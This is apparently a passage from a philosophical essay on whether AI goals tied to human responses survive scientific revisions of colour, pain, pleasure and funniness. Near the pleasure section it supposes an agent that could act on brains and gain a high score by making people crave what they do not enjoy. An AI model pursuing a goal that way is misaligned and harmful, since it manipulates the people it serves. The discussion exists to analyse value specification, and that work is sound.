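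Alex Byrne and David Hilbert defend physicalism, the view that colours are physical properties of surfaces. Every surface has a reflectance, which is its disposition to reflect a certain proportion of the light at each wavelength. Surfaces with different reflectances, called metamers, can look the same, so a physicalist identifies a colour with a type of reflectance. On this view, redness would still exist if every observer died. Byrne and Hilbert compared their inquiry to a biologist's study of what humans can digest, as opposed to what people call food. This is a strange comparison for physicalists to choose, because what humans can digest depends on the human digestive system.

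Pautz raises a difficulty for physicalism that bears on the formula. Blue resembles purple more than it resembles green, but the typical reflectance of blue objects is, if anything, closer to that of green objects than purple ones. The resemblance people see seems to come from their neural responses. Byrne and Hilbert replied that there are four basic hues, reddish, greenish, yellowish and bluish, and that each is a large group of reflectances. Blue resembles purple because both belong to the bluish group, and green doesn't. Pautz doubts that this reply can be extended to smell, because nobody has found a short list of basic smells. Two molecules with very different structures both smell of citrus, while a third, at least as similar to one of them as they are to each other, smells of mint. If colour and smell need the same kind of theory, as Byrne and Hilbert themselves expect, a reply that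 works only for colour is not enough.

The error theory holds that objects have no colours of the kind people see in them. As Adams and Hansen present the argument, people ordinarily think of colours as intrinsic properties, which an object has regardless of its relations to anything else, but scientists have found that objects have no such colours. Paul Boghossian and David Velleman defended a version of the theory in 1989, holding that visual experience projects qualities of the visual field onto objects. On this view, the concept of colour failed but people kept applying it. They still sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour, much as they still plan picnics around sunset although the sun does not move round the earth.

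David Chalmers told a story about the same loss in *Perception and the Fall from Eden* (2006). In Eden, apples had perfect redness, a simple quality spread over their surfaces, and people were directly acquainted with it. Then people ate from the Tree of Illusion and found that a thing could look different at different times without changing. After they ate from the Tree of Science, they learned that light, surfaces and nerves explain everything about seeing apples, without any need for perfect redness. Chalmers thought that visual experience still presents apples as perfectly red, so in that respect it is always mistaken. But he also thought that apples have a lesser redness, the property that normally causes reddish experiences, and that this is enough to make ordinary judgements about their colour true. The original concept failed, but a successor that depends on human responses serves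 most of the same purposes.

If Chalmers's story of Eden is right, colour words still apply because people switched, perhaps without noticing, to a concept that physics could not disturb. That would make colour's record less reassuring. An agent whose goal was to fill the world with perfect redness would be in the same position as Tegmark's AI with its souls. It could adopt the successor concept, but nothing in its goal would require it to, and the successor might be worth nothing to it. The formula V = v(r(p)) protects a goal only if the value already depended on responses before physics changed.

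Brown and Macpherson, in *Introduction to the Philosophy of Colour*, point out that several theories of colour have counterparts in theories of value, including the views that values are objective, that they are relative, and that all claims about them are mistaken. Someone who thinks unfairness is as much a part of an act as perfect redness was of the apple will be disappointed in the same way.

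### Was there one concept to lose?

Adams and Hansen collected evidence against an assumption made by most of these theories, that ordinary people share a single idea of colour. Two surveys asked people whether colour is an intrinsic property of an object or depends on the observer. In a 2010 study by Jonathan Cohen and Shaun Nichols, 35.5 per cent of participants consistently gave answers that fit the view that colour is intrinsic, compared with 65.5 per cent for shape. Of the individual answers about colour, 47 per cent fit the view that colour depends on the observer and 53 per cent went against it.

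Roberts and colleagues asked different questions in 2014 and got a different result. They found that 72.3 per cent of participants agreed that there is an absolute fact about an object's colour regardless of how it appears to anyone, and 85.9 per cent said the same about shape. The difference between the two figures was not statistically significant. It was significant among participants with postgraduate training in philosophy, of whom 64.7 per cent agreed about colour and 92.9 per cent about shape. Roberts and colleagues concluded that people without such training clearly think of colour as intrinsic. Adams and Hansen reply that a substantial minority disagreed, and that people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. Nobody had tested the opposite statement to see whether the figures would reverse.

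One person may also think of colour in more than one way. Adams and Hansen describe a truck driver who backs into an alley and sees someone's red Santa Claus outfit in the side mirror. Most people would say that the outfit stays red in the dark or when the driver looks away, but that the mirror doesn't stay red. The colours in a mirror, like those of a rainbow, seem to depend on the light and the viewer. People can even switch between the two ways of thinking about one object. John Ruskin pointed out to drawing students that strongly sunlit grass can look a dusty yellow, but a gardener looking at the same grass will still call it green.

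Adams and Hansen also think some of Johnston's five beliefs are products of history. The belief that a thing's colour causes it to look that way uses a modern idea of cause. Aristotle held that nobody could understand that kind of cause without also understanding what the thing was for. So a person in another century could have seen yellow and spoken fluently about it without holding the belief in Johnston's form.

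This evidence makes the record harder to interpret, because there may be no single answer to whether "the" concept of colour survived. People who thought of colours as the scholastics did had to give up more than people who thought of them as looks. The way people applied colour words changed less than any of these ideas about what colour is, so a designer who wanted to use colour in a goal would do better to rely on how people match and sort things than on what they say colour is.

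### The colour "olo"

A recent experiment separated colour from the physics of light more sharply than metamers do. In the simplified model above, no light can excite the M cones alone, because any light in band 2 or band 3 also excites the L cones. Real eyes have the same limitation, so ordinary light cannot produce a response of M cones only, written (0, 1, 0). Fong and colleagues tried to produce it by aiming a laser at individual M cones, and called the resulting colour "olo".

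They first mapped a patch of each subject's retina and recorded the type of each of its 1,000 to 2,000 cones. An infrared camera then tracked the eye's constant small movements while a visible laser delivered about 100,000 tiny pulses of light per second to the chosen cones. The subject saw a small coloured square, 0.9 degrees across, slightly to one side of where they were looking. For comparison, the machine aimed each pulse two cones away from its target in randomly chosen trials.

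Five people with normal colour vision made 222 colour matches. Three were co-authors who knew the purpose of the study but not which condition they were seeing, and the other two did not know its purpose. In each trial the subject adjusted a second square until it matched the laser square. Even light of a single wavelength, which gives the most saturated colours in ordinary vision, could not match olo until the subject added white light to olo. The best matches then lay between 501 and 512 nanometres, in the teal range. Subjects called olo "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish", and consistently rated its saturation 4 out of 4, against an average of 2.9 for single-wavelength lights of matching hue. When the pulses missed their targets, the square went back to the laser's ordinary colour.

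The machine didn't isolate the M cones perfectly. Fong and colleagues estimated that the intended cell captured only a third of the light the cones absorbed, and its neighbours captured the other two-thirds. They therefore claimed only a partial expansion of the range of human colours, not the full step to (0, 1, 0). The study had only five subjects, but each of them needed the white light, so the result did not depend on an average.

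Whether olo is a new colour depends on what counts as one. Mollon, in the article from Gonville & Caius College, called the experiment an impressive achievement but said that olo is not a new hue, only a more saturated teal than people normally see. He also doubted the claim that nobody had seen it before. Staring at the complementary colour and then looking at a blue-green light can also push the eye's signals beyond their normal range, and he thought only an experiment could show whether the result matches olo. Fong and colleagues knew of such methods but considered the resulting colours too fleeting to measure precisely. In *Scientists claim to have discovered 'new colour' no one has seen before*, Khalil reported for the BBC that the vision scientist John Barbur called the claim of a new colour "open to argument". Ren Ng, a co-author and subject, compared seeing olo to seeing red for the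 first time after seeing only pale pinks.

The experiment supports the idea that colour follows the response. Using a single 543-nanometre laser, whose light ordinarily looks green, Fong and colleagues produced colours from orange through yellow to blue-green by changing only which cones the light reached. The wavelength alone does not explain the difference, because it also depends on where the light landed on the retina. Physicalists would have to say either that the subjects saw a colour the light did not have, or that olo is a type of reflectance that no surface has.

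Olo also reveals a gap in the formula that has nothing to do with new physics. The rule v gives values to responses, and until the experiment nobody had reason to include this one. A goal that listed the acceptable colours one by one would not cover olo, but one stated in terms of hue and saturation could be extended to it, since the subjects easily placed olo among the blue-greens. Ball writes in *Is there a colour never seen before* that the brain interprets the unusual signal within its usual frame of reference, as a kind of green. A response that fitted no existing frame would leave v undefined for that response.

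## What if science revises the response itself, as it may for pain and pleasantness?

The formula V(p) = v(r(p)) keeps a goal well defined when physicists change their description of the world, because the rule v takes only people's responses as inputs. But "pain" and "pleasure" belong to the ontology of everyday psychology, which scientists who study the mind could also revise. They might find that one of these words covers two different responses, or that nothing has all the features people believe pain to have. A designer who had written v for the old list of responses would then have de Blanc's problem again, this time because of a change in psychology.

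### What feels like pain is pain

A thing can feel hot without being hot, but anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, traced this difference to how people identify pain. The feeling of pain is the pain itself, whereas the feeling of heat is only a sign of heat.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* shows that ordinary usage also treats pain as an experience. John has an excruciating experience that seems to come from his thigh. If "pain" referred to physical damage in the thigh, John would have no pain when he had the experience without the damage, as happens to people who feel pain in an amputated leg. He would also have pain when a perfect anaesthetic removed the experience but left the damage. Hardly anyone who understands the word would accept either result. The International Association for the Study of Pain, whose definition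 most researchers and doctors use, calls pain an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" and advises doctors to accept reports of it even when they can find no injury.

Discoveries about the causes of pain therefore can't show that people were wrong to think they were in pain. If biologists learned that nerves don't cause toothache, or physicists learned that nerves aren't made of particles, everyone who had ever had a toothache would still have had one. Beliefs about colour are easier to challenge, since Boghossian and Velleman could argue that canaries only look yellow. It would be much stranger to argue that a toothache only seems to hurt, although some philosophers have come close to it.

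The same reasoning makes it hard to say which physical systems have pain. Identity theorists hold that pain is a brain state, traditionally the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Kripke argued that if this is true, it is necessarily true, because "pain" and "C-fibre firing" each pick out the same phenomenon in every possible situation. C-fibres could then never fire without pain, yet it seems that they could. An identity theorist may answer that molecular motion without heat also seems possible, though it isn't. Kripke agreed about heat, and explained that it seems possible because molecules could move without anybody feeling the motion as heat. He thought that no such explanation works for pain, because if C-fibres fire and nobody feels pain, there is no pain.

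He illustrated the point by imagining God creating the world. God only has to set molecules moving to create heat. But to create pain, it seems that God has to make creatures whose C-fibres fire and also make them feel the firing as pain, rather than as a tickle, as warmth or as nothing.

Kripke thought this counted heavily against the usual forms of materialism, but he granted that it was no proof and that he knew virtually nothing about C-fibres. Polger and Sufka advise reading "C-fibres" as a placeholder for whatever neuroscientists eventually find, since not all pains are C-fibre firings. In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine agreed that philosophers can't explain why pain and C-fibre firing seem separable in the way they can explain why it seems that water might not have been H₂O. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* replies to Kripke by arguing that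 the heat and pain identities are alike and that loose formulations made them look different.

The dispute matters for the formula because people's responses can be written as r(p) only if the physical state of the world fixes them. If Kripke was right, a complete description of the particles could leave open whether anything hurts. An agent would then need a further principle linking physical states to pains, which no advance in physics would supply.

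### A new kind of brain

Suppose an agent with the goal of reducing pain meets a creature whose nervous system is very unlike a human one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts how Hilary Putnam used such cases in 1967 to argue against identity theory, which holds that pain is one type of brain state. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, so if the theory is true, that state must occur in all of them. Putnam thought this very unlikely given how much their brains differ. A robot, or a Martian full of green slime, might also feel pain without any state like ours.

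Functionalists identify pain by its causes and effects. Injury causes it, and it causes the belief that one is in pain, the desire for relief, and behaviour such as crying out and nursing the wound. On this view, any inner state with these causes and effects is pain, whatever it consists of, so the Martian is in pain if the slime plays this role.

David Lewis defended identity theory by comparing pain to a winning lottery number. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" contradict each other unless one is about this week and the other about last week. In the same way, pain could be C-fibre firing in humans and something else in molluscs. Other philosophers pointed out that physicists already treat temperature like this. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, in a solid it is something slightly different, and even a vacuum without molecules can have a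 temperature. Jaegwon Kim thought scientific explanation normally produces such local identities.

Lewis later added the case of a madman. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach puts him into the brain state that is pain in other people. This state makes him snap his fingers and think about mathematics, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis held that this man is in pain, because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in his species. The theories agree about an ordinary injured human and disagree about the strange cases:

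| Who is in pain? | Pain is the human brain state | Pain is any state with the right causes and effects | Pain is the state that plays this role in the creature's species (Lewis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Martian who behaves as we do | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lewis's madman | Yes | No | Yes |

The first row is the same throughout, so designers who tested an agent only on ordinary people would not learn which theory it was following. The difference would appear only when the agent met a new kind of mind, and no human reports would help it decide. Recent critics think the disagreement affects fewer animals than Putnam supposed. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*, Lawrence Shapiro, Thomas Polger and others question how often one mental state has many physical forms. If they are right, a monkey's pain and a human's may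 be the same brain state, and the theories would agree about monkeys but still disagree about robots.

### Could science show that there are no pains?

In 1981, Paul Churchland defended a more radical view called *eliminative materialism*. He argued that everyday psychology is a theory of what makes people act, and a poor one, since it explains little about sleep, learning or mental illness and has hardly improved since ancient Greece. Scientists might therefore replace it, as chemists replaced the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were thought to release. The terms of everyday psychology would then turn out to refer to nothing. Churchland's main targets were beliefs and desires, but Richard Rorty had made a similar suggestion about sensations in the 1960s. He thought that people might one day stop mentioning pains and report the state of their nerves instead, just as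 they had stopped explaining some illnesses by demons.

The comparison with demons doesn't fit pain very well. People introduced demons to explain their illnesses, and they were still ill after they stopped believing in demons. Pain is more like the illness than the demon. Someone with a toothache who starts complaining about his C-fibres instead of his pain has changed his vocabulary, but he still has the toothache.

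Daniel Dennett argued in 1978 that the ordinary concept of pain is incoherent. He took common sense to hold both that pains are essentially awful and that people can't be wrong about their own pains. He then considered patients who had undergone a lobotomy or taken morphine, many of whom said that they were still in pain but that it no longer bothered them. If such a patient can't be wrong, she has a pain that isn't awful, which is impossible if pains are essentially awful. Dennett concluded that nothing could have all the features people attribute to pain, and that the ordinary concept would not survive giving up either belief.

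Rob Kaufman replied that people can weaken the beliefs. If pains are *normally* awful, the contradiction disappears, and almost every pain anyone has had is still a pain. Kaufman, Earl Conee and others also denied that the two beliefs were ever part of the ordinary concept. People who hear the full story about the lobotomy patients are surprised, but they conclude that pain is more complicated than they thought, not that there are no pains.

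Valerie Hardcastle argued in *The Myth of Pain* (1999) that pain is too complicated for the everyday concept of it. A pain has a sensory part, which includes its location and intensity, and an affective part, which makes it unpleasant and makes people want it to stop. It also has a cognitive part, which includes memories and beliefs about the injury. These parts can occur separately, and Hardcastle thought people should replace the idea of pain as a simple sensation with an account of the biological systems involved.

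Jennifer Corns accepted that scientists may have no use for a single category of pain. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she denied this was a reason to abandon the everyday concept. Botanists have no category of weeds, but the concept is still useful to gardeners. People use the word "pain" to ask for help, to explain why they stopped running and to accuse somebody of cruelty, and none of these uses requires a single mechanism. Pain can therefore keep its role in people's concerns even if a particular theory of it is abandoned.

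This reply is enough for ordinary conversation but may not be enough for an agent's goal. A nurse can give morphine to a patient in agony without deciding whether the pain has gone or has only stopped bothering the patient. An agent that must assign a number to the patient's state has to decide, because the sensation may be as strong as before even though the distress has gone.

### Pain that doesn't hurt

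The most extreme reports of such a split concern *pain asymbolia*, a rare condition that Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described in 1928 in patients with brain damage. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind 2023) reviews reports of patients who smiled or laughed while doctors pricked them hard enough to draw blood. Some offered another part of the body to be pricked. One said, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me".

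In a 1988 study, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues examined six patients, none of whom complained or became angry when the researchers pinched them, pricked them or bent their joints too far. They gave three of the six electric shocks of increasing strength. These patients first called the shock painful at an average of 5.1 milliamperes, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people, a difference the researchers did not count as significant. The range between the first painful shock and the first intolerable one was more than six times as large for the patients as for the healthy people. This suggests that the patients noticed pain at roughly the usual point but didn't mind it. But the groups were very small, and a threshold about 30 per cent higher is not obviously normal.

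Philosophers have explained the condition in several ways:

- Nikola Grahek thought that asymbolics feel pain without its painfulness.
- Colin Klein holds that pain is a command from the body to protect some part of it. Asymbolics still receive the command but no longer care about their bodies, so they treat it like a policeman's shout meant for somebody else.
- David Bain holds that a pain is unpleasant when it presents damage as bad for the person. People who don't care about their bodies don't experience the damage as bad, so their pains aren't unpleasant.

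Griffith and Kind doubt that patients with asymbolia are in pain. Many of them also have trouble understanding speech, which makes their answers hard to interpret. Schilder and Stengel asked one woman the leading question "Did that hurt?", and she replied that it did but that she didn't know what it really was, and that perhaps it was her heart. In a later group of ten patients, two remembered the doctors inflicting pain but said they had not felt it. Five recovered as their ability to understand language returned. Griffith and Kind also object that Grahek wanted to treat pain as essentially complex, yet counted an experience with only one of its components as pain. They suggest that asymbolia is a symptom with several causes, like muteness, which can come from damage to the brain or to the vocal cords.

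If they are right, asymbolia doesn't prove that pain and suffering can separate. The lobotomy and morphine cases still suggest that they can, though less clearly, because those patients wince at a pinprick like anyone else. Masochists are weaker evidence because, according to The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Pain Isn't Painful*, a masochist may find a whipping unpleasant and still want it for the sake of something else.

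A designer who asks an agent to reduce pain should therefore say whether this means the sensation or its unpleasantness. Most people who see an anaesthetist would settle for losing only the unpleasantness. But an agent that permanently removed it from everyone would endanger them, because pain warns people about injuries, and patients born unable to feel pain tend to die young.

### If the felt quality is an illusion

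Illusionists about consciousness are sceptical about the feeling itself. Keith Frankish, who named the position in 2016, holds that introspection misleads people. When they attend to a toothache, it seems to have a private quality that they can't describe to anyone who hasn't felt it. According to Frankish, nothing has such a quality. The brain represents its own states as having it, much as error theorists think vision represents canaries as having a yellow that they lack. Illusionists accept that people with toothache groan, lose sleep and sincerely say they are in agony.

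Kripke held that to seem to be in pain is to be in pain. Whether this refutes illusionism about pain depends on what "seem" means. For Kripke, for a pain to seem a certain way to someone is for it to feel that way. For an illusionist, it seems that way if the person's brain represents it so and the person is disposed to believe it, neither of which requires any felt quality. They disagree about whether seeming involves anything more than this representation and disposition.

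François Kammerer asked in 2019 what illusionism implies about the badness of pain. Many people think that pain is bad because of how it feels. If an illusionist agrees, and nothing has that felt quality, then no pain has ever been bad for that reason. An agent meant to reduce bad feelings in this sense would be like Tegmark's AI whose goal involved souls, because nothing it did would change its score. An illusionist who denies that badness comes from felt quality has to say what it does come from.

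A natural answer is that pain is bad because it distresses people, takes over their attention, spoils their plans and makes them desperate for it to stop. Pain still has these effects if illusionism is true. Yudkowsky's default rule for heat likewise implies that if pain turns out to be a state with these effects, people should go on caring about that state as they cared about pain.

This answer shows that people would probably keep their concern, but it doesn't show that they had the same concept all along. Someone who cared only about the private quality would have lost something, like the people in Chalmers's story who learned that apples have no perfect redness. The answer also affects which creatures' pain counts as bad. If distress and disruption are what makes pain bad, the Martian's pain is as bad as a human's, and we don't need to settle whether there is some further way it feels.

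### Is pleasure one response?

"Pleasant" seemed one of the best candidates for a response-dependent concept, because a warm bath is pleasant if it has the power to give people pleasure in suitable conditions. But a goal that relies on this power is only as clear as the idea of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) uses "pleasure" broadly, for the positive side of all joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment. Philosophers disagree about what these have in common.

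On felt-quality theories, people call experiences pleasant because of a feeling that all pleasant experiences share. The usual objection is that a warm bath, a good joke and a finished crossword don't seem to share any feeling. Shelly Kagan suggested that pleasure may be more like loudness. Nobody can hear loudness apart from some sound, yet people can compare the loudness of a trumpet and a waterfall, which sound quite different. Pleasant experiences could similarly differ in every other way but all have a position on a single scale.

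Attitude theorists think that an experience is pleasant because of a person's attitude to it. On one version, a sensation is a pleasure if the person wants it, for its own sake, while having it. This easily explains how a bath and a crossword can both be pleasant. But, as in the Euthyphro problem, it seems to reverse the order of explanation, since people usually think they want the bath to continue because it is pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on pain includes the same objection to the theory that pain hurts because people want it to stop.

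Other accounts move even further from treating pleasure as a simple feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Ryle denied that pleasure is ever an episode of conscious experience, and Fred Feldman holds that it is purely an attitude towards a state of affairs and need not involve any feeling. Somebody could therefore take pleasure in her daughter's passing an exam without having any special sensation. Elizabeth Anscombe objected to hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise pleasure, because she thought a momentary feeling can't by itself explain what is good.

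An agent could ignore this dispute if people always wanted experiences exactly as much as they enjoyed them, because the agent would measure the same thing whichever theory was true. But experiments on animals suggest that wanting and enjoying depend on partly separate brain systems.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

In the 1980s many neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food and drugs. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues tested this by filming rats' faces as the rats tasted different solutions. They put each solution into the rat's mouth through a thin tube, so that the rat tasted it whether or not it wanted to eat. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine. Human babies make similar faces. Berridge used these reactions to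 measure what he calls "liking", in quotation marks because a facial reaction is not a report of conscious pleasure.

In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. Yet they still made the usual faces at the taste of sugar and quinine, whereas sugar should have lost its appeal if dopamine produced pleasure. They had apparently lost the motivation to get food, which Berridge calls "wanting", but kept the "liking".

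In 2003, Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues studied mutant mice with about 70 per cent more dopamine than usual in the gaps between their brain cells. These mice ran to a sweet reward more directly than ordinary mice and paused less on the way. But when the researchers put sugar in the mice's mouths, the mutants showed no more signs of "liking" it than ordinary mice did.

Rats can even "want" something they have only ever disliked. Mike Robinson and Berridge reported in 2013 that they had taught rats to associate a lever with a squirt of water far saltier than the sea. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them injections that made them short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it before tasting any salt in that state. They could not have been acting on a memory of the salt tasting good, because it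 never had.

"Liking" has its own chemistry. In 2005 Peciña and Berridge injected a drug that acts like the brain's natural opioids into rats' nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Injections throughout the area they tested made the rats eat more, but only injections in a spot of about one cubic millimetre made their facial reactions to sugar more positive.

The evidence for humans is less clear. Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble or shop compulsively when they take drugs that act on the dopamine system, which fits the idea of increased "wanting". In a 2025 review, thirty years after they first applied the idea to addiction, Terry Robinson and Berridge still held that addictive drugs can make people want them more and more without enjoying them more. But Laura Ferreri and colleagues found in 2019 that 27 people, each tested on three occasions, enjoyed music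 more after a drug that raises dopamine than after a placebo, and less after one that blocks it. Wanting and pleasure may therefore be less separate for music than for sugar, or people's reports of pleasure may include some of their wanting.

### Told to increase pleasure

Suppose designers gave an agent the goal of increasing pleasure when everyone thought of pleasure as one quantity, P. Psychologists then replace P with two quantities, w for wanting and l for liking. In familiar cases the two were equal, so an experience with a pleasure score of 5 had w = 5 and l = 5. The old goal gives a score to all such cases, but not to cases where w and l differ.

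The agent has to choose between a gambling app, which people crave and barely enjoy (w = 9, l = 3), and an evening with friends, which they enjoy more than they expected to (w = 4, l = 6). At least four rules agree with the old goal whenever w equals l:

| Rule | Gambling app | Evening with friends |
|---|---|---|
| Count wanting | 9 | 4 |
| Count liking | 3 | 6 |
| Take the average | 6 | 5 |
| Take the smaller number | 3 | 4 |

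Two of the rules favour the app and two favour the evening. Past cases in which w and l were equal cannot show which rule is right, because all four rules fit every such case.

The agent might follow de Blanc and look for the old state that most resembles the new one. If it measures resemblance by squared distance, it picks the value of P that minimizes (w − P)² + (l − P)². That value is always the average, (w + l)/2, so the agent would choose the app. Few people would agree that the app is what they had meant by pleasure, so a mathematically natural translation can still miss the reason anyone cared about the old quantity.

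People who think pleasure is good usually have enjoyment in mind, and people with addictions often complain of craving things they no longer enjoy. This favours counting liking rather than wanting. Philosophers who define pleasure by desire needn't prefer the app either, because they mean a desire for an experience while somebody is having it. Berridge's "wanting" is a pull towards a reward that a cue can set off before the reward arrives, and a gambler may feel it while sincerely wishing he didn't.

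Deciding to count liking may not settle the matter, because liking could also split into conscious and unconscious forms. In 2005 Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger showed people pictures of happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty participants poured and drank more of a fruit drink after the happy faces, yet reported no change in how they felt. If some such reactions are "liking" without conscious enjoyment, a designer would have to decide whether they count. A felt-quality theorist would probably leave them out, while an agent that measured "liking" by facial expressions or brain activity would include them.

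A cautious agent could score each thing by the smaller of the two numbers, so that only things people both want and like score high. It would never recommend the app over the evening, but it would undervalue a concert that someone didn't want to attend and then loved (w = 1, l = 8).

The choice of rule matters more as the agent becomes more powerful. People usually want meals, baths and evenings with friends about as much as they like them, so the rules seldom score them very differently. An agent that could act directly on people's brains might raise wanting or liking without the other, as Peciña and Berridge did in animals. If it counted wanting, or took the average, it could get a very high score by making people crave something they didn't enjoy.

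## Do funniness and fairness depend on responses as colour does?

If "funny" works like "red", a goal about jokes needs only a reliable account of what amuses people. But the amusement a joke elicits can differ from the amusement it merits, so there are two ways of tying funniness to amusement:

x is funny if and only if x would amuse people with an ordinary sense of humour in ordinary conditions.

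x is funny if and only if x merits amusement.

The first equation has the same form as the one for "red". It accounts for the tired audience and the manager's employees, because exhaustion is not an ordinary condition and polite laughter is not amusement. It fits less well with the way people argue about what is funny. If a friend thinks a grey shirt is green, we take it to the window and look again, but if she thinks a bad comedian is hilarious, we give her reasons. We might say that the punchline was obvious, or that the impression missed what is odd about the man being imitated. These reasons sometimes change what she finds funny, and even when they don't, she may admit that she laughed at something feeble.

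John McDowell modelled value on colour, but he argued in a 1985 essay that a colour merely causes an experience, whereas a value merits the attitude people take towards it. Danger is a simple case. A harmless spider may terrify a whole town, but it doesn't merit the fear, and the fear doesn't make it dangerous. David Wiggins extended the idea to funniness. He thought people could say more about the funny than that it makes them laugh, and that a property and people's response to it develop together. As people discuss jokes, they notice more in them and come to find different things amusing.

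Accounts of the second kind, called *fitting-attitude theories*, hold that to be funny is to be a fitting object of amusement, just as to be admirable is to be a fitting object of admiration. In *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, King distinguishes this view from the dispositional one, which the first equation expresses, and argues that the fitting-attitude view has advantages but also problems of its own.

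Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have worked out the view in detail for funniness. They think philosophers have paid too much attention to moral values and neglected others, such as the funny, the disgusting and the fearsome, as Olson (2023) explains in a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism*. D'Arms and Jacobson explain these values through sentiments, which are dispositions to have emotions such as amusement, disgust and fear.

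### The moralistic fallacy

Suppose a mourner at a funeral whispers a joke about how stingy the dead man was. Nobody should laugh, because laughing would hurt the widow. The joke can still be funny, and its funniness is part of why the people nearby find it hard not to laugh.

D'Arms and Jacobson call the mistaken inference the *moralistic fallacy*. As Yao restates their argument, calling an emotion "appropriate" can mean either that it is morally proper to feel it or that it is fitting, meaning that it represents its object accurately. Their standard example is envy, which presents a rival as having something good that the envious person lacks. Someone can agree that the rival has it, so that envy is fitting, and still think it wrong to be envious.

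The same mistake is possible in the other direction. If a dictator threatens to shoot anyone who isn't amused by his joke, everyone has an excellent reason to be amused, but the joke is no funnier. We therefore have to ask three separate questions about a joke:

| Case | Does it amuse people? | Is amusement fitting? | Is it all right to laugh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good joke, exhausted audience | No | Yes | Yes |
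| Feeble joke, audience that has breathed laughing gas | Yes | No | Yes |
| Good joke whispered at a funeral | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent that counted laughs would get the first two rows wrong, and one that learned "funny" from people's moral approval would get the third wrong.

Not everyone accepts that morality and funniness are so separate. Gaut (1998), in *Just Joking*, describes a moralist who thinks that a joke which rests on a vicious stereotype isn't funny at all. Gaut himself takes a milder view. He argues that a joke invites its audience to be amused by taking up a certain attitude, such as contempt for a group of people. If the attitude is unethical, the audience has a reason not to respond as invited, which makes the response unmerited to that extent and the joke less funny. D'Arms and Jacobson object that having a reason not to respond doesn't show that the response is unmerited,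 since the mourners also had such a reason.

*Beyond a Joke* defends Gaut's argument against another critic, Noël Carroll, by claiming that people can be amused only by something they appraise as benign. If this is true, somebody who takes a joke's cruelty seriously will stop being amused, and no moral rule about laughing is needed to explain why. A person may also laugh at a joke because he wrongly thinks it harmless, and his amusement is then inaccurate as well as unkind. This makes cruelty relevant to funniness in a way that D'Arms and Jacobson's objection doesn't obviously address. The same reasoning would not apply to the joke at the funeral, which does no harm unless somebody laughs.

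Shoemaker also thinks the funny and the moral are connected. He accepts that each domain has its own standards, but argues that the properties in each affect people's reasons for responding in the other, and that people may be open to criticism for how they respond to cruel jokes or insults. On such a view, the wit of an insult might be a reason to be less angry about it, without making it any less of an insult. His main purpose is to argue against philosophers who think psychopaths can be morally criticised even though they can't grasp moral reasons.

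### What settles merit?

Amusement is fitting if it represents the joke accurately, and it presumably represents the joke as funny. So saying that a joke is funny if it merits amusement is circular, because it merits amusement if it is funny. This doesn't help an agent that has to score jokes, so something else has to determine which ones merit amusement.

We might try to explain what makes a joke merit amusement by listing features of the joke itself. Fear is fitting when something is dangerous, and it is fairly easy to define danger without mentioning fear, as being likely to cause harm. Many theorists of humour think that amusement is a response to incongruity, so perhaps a joke merits amusement if it sets up an expectation and breaks it in a harmless way that makes sense afterwards. But a surprising proof in geometry does all that, and mathematicians rarely find it funny. D'Arms and Jacobson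 claim that there is no response-independent account of fitting amusement, fear or pride. Berker's *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* (2025) challenges that claim.

Puns, pratfalls and deadpan insults seem to have little in common except the response they cause, like red things on the dispositional view. If that is right, funniness depends on the response. If Berker's challenge succeeds, someone could in principle identify funny things by their features alone, and funniness would be more like squareness. The concept might still survive a revolution in physics, since expectations and surprises are not part of physics, but its survival would no longer depend on laughter.

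Another candidate is the response of good judges. David Hume thought the standard of taste came from critics with sharp senses, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. A designer could adapt this to jokes by choosing people who are alert, have heard many jokes, understand the references and are not the target. We can check these qualities without first knowing which jokes are funny. The formula V(p) = v(r(p)) then still applies, with r restricted to the judges' amusement. But it is hard to explain why their amusement should count for everyone else. Professional comedians have heard thousands of jokes and often prefer ones that leave an audience cold, so experience may change a sense of humour as much as it improves it. King distinguishes descriptive from normative ideal observers. If we describe the observers by their psychology, we can ask why their responses set the standard,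 and if we describe them as people who respond as they should, the account becomes circular again.

The standard might instead come from the way people correct their own amusement. David Velleman holds, as D'Arms reports, that people's emotions are regulated by their idea of what it would make sense to feel, and that being amused by something amounts to finding it funny only when the amusement is regulated in this way. Suppose 100 people hear two jokes, and joke A amuses 80 of them while joke B amuses 50. After talking it over, 50 of those amused by A decide that they were only laughing at the performer's silly voice, while 45 of those amused by B stand by their reaction. An agent that counts all the laughs will prefer A by 80 to 50, but one that counts only the laughs people endorse will prefer B by 45 to 30.

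On this account the value depends on two things, people's responses r and the standards s by which they correct them:

V(p) = v(r(p), s(p))

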